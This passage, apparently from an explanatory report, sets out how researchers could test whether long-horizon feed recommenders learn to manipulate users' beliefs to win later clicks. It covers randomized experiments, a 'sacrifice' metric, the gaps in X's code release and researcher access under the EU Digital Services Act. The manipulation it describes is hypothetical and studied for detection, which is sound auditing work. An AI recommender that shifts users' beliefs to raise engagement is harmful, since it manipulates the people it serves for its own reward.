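2. It assigns users to the recommenders at random and leaves them there for those months.
3. Researchers survey the users' beliefs before, during and after this period.
4. All users then get the same feed for a few weeks, while the researchers keep recording their clicks and beliefs.

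If the long-horizon recommenders have learned to tamper, their users should click less at some stage, change their beliefs more, and then click more than the other users, even on the shared feed. Comparing clicks on the shared feed separates users who have become more likely to click from a feed that has become better at serving them. If beliefs change equally in both groups, the change is more likely to be a side effect of pursuing engagement.

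Even the full pattern would not prove harm, because a long-horizon recommender might get its later clicks by avoiding clickbait, as in the earlier example. Researchers would have to survey users about trust and satisfaction as well as politics, and examine which items the recommender used to produce the change.

Such a test needs many people, because detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations in beliefs takes about 17,400 completed final surveys per group. Stray and colleagues collected 16,823 surveys when people signed up but only 3,739 at the end, or 22 per cent. At that rate, each group would have to start with about 78,000 people. Liu and colleagues think their samples, of at most 2,826 people per experiment, were already close to the limit for studies that take so much of participants' time. A platform could recruit far more by asking its own users.

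Researchers with access to the recommender itself could instead check whether it gives up clicks now to get more later. For each recommendation, they would calculate

sacrifice = r(best available item) − r(item shown),

where r is the expected immediate reward. For a right-wing item shown to Kasirzadeh and Evans's strong-left user, this is the loss of 0.3 clicks calculated earlier. A myopic recommender makes no such sacrifices, apart from those that exploration or hand-written rules require.

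Giving up immediate clicks is not enough to show that a recommender is tampering with its users. It may be finding out what a new user likes, or adding variety so that she doesn't get bored. If it is exploring, it should do so less often as it learns about her, and if it is adding variety, its choices should not depend on whether an item changes her beliefs. A recommender is more suspicious if it keeps giving up clicks with users it knows well, does so mostly with people who are easy to influence, and recovers the lost clicks only after those people have changed.

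X's published formula makes part of this check easy, because the feed sorts posts by their immediate score, apart from openly stated rules such as one that lowers the scores of repeated posts from the same author. The May 2026 release also includes a small trained version of the ranking model, which outsiders can run on invented user histories. This is not the full model that serves the feed, however, and outsiders can't confirm that X runs the published code.

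Bekavac and Mayer show how much a code release can leave out. In a repository of about 615,000 lines, they traced the 2025 version of X's feed from the finished timeline back to the components that produced it. They found 13 places where the running code depended on something missing from the release, such as a model or a list of settings. Ranking and filtering were among the parts they could inspect least. In some cases they could see that the code requested a score from a language model, but could not see the model or its instructions.

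### What researchers can get access to

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers two routes to data from very large platforms. Article 40(12) covers public data. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request non-public data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and public health. Records of a feed's candidate posts, its predictions and the posts it showed would be enough to calculate sacrifices.

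The vetting process has been open since October 2025, but it started slowly. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported on 20 May 2026 that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and that none had yet obtained access. The day before, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to help start the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some applicants had already been rejected by then, including Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), who described their request in *If at first you don't succeed* to help others.

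Researchers may have to sue to get even public data from a platform. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International free access to its public data until the end of June, so that the group could study risks to the Hungarian election (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, 2026). Public posts can show what people wrote and shared, but not what the feed showed each person or what the platform's algorithm predicted they would do.

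The scope of vetted access is also unsettled. Bekavac and Mayer (November 2026) point out that Article 40(4) doesn't mention source code, though it doesn't exclude it either. Regulators have a clearer power, since Article 40(3) lets them demand an explanation of how a recommender works. A right to data would not, in any case, oblige a platform to run an experiment for a researcher, such as training a second recommender. Researchers might have more success requesting the results of tests that a platform has already run, particularly any that compared short and long horizons, although such tests rarely include surveys of what users believe.
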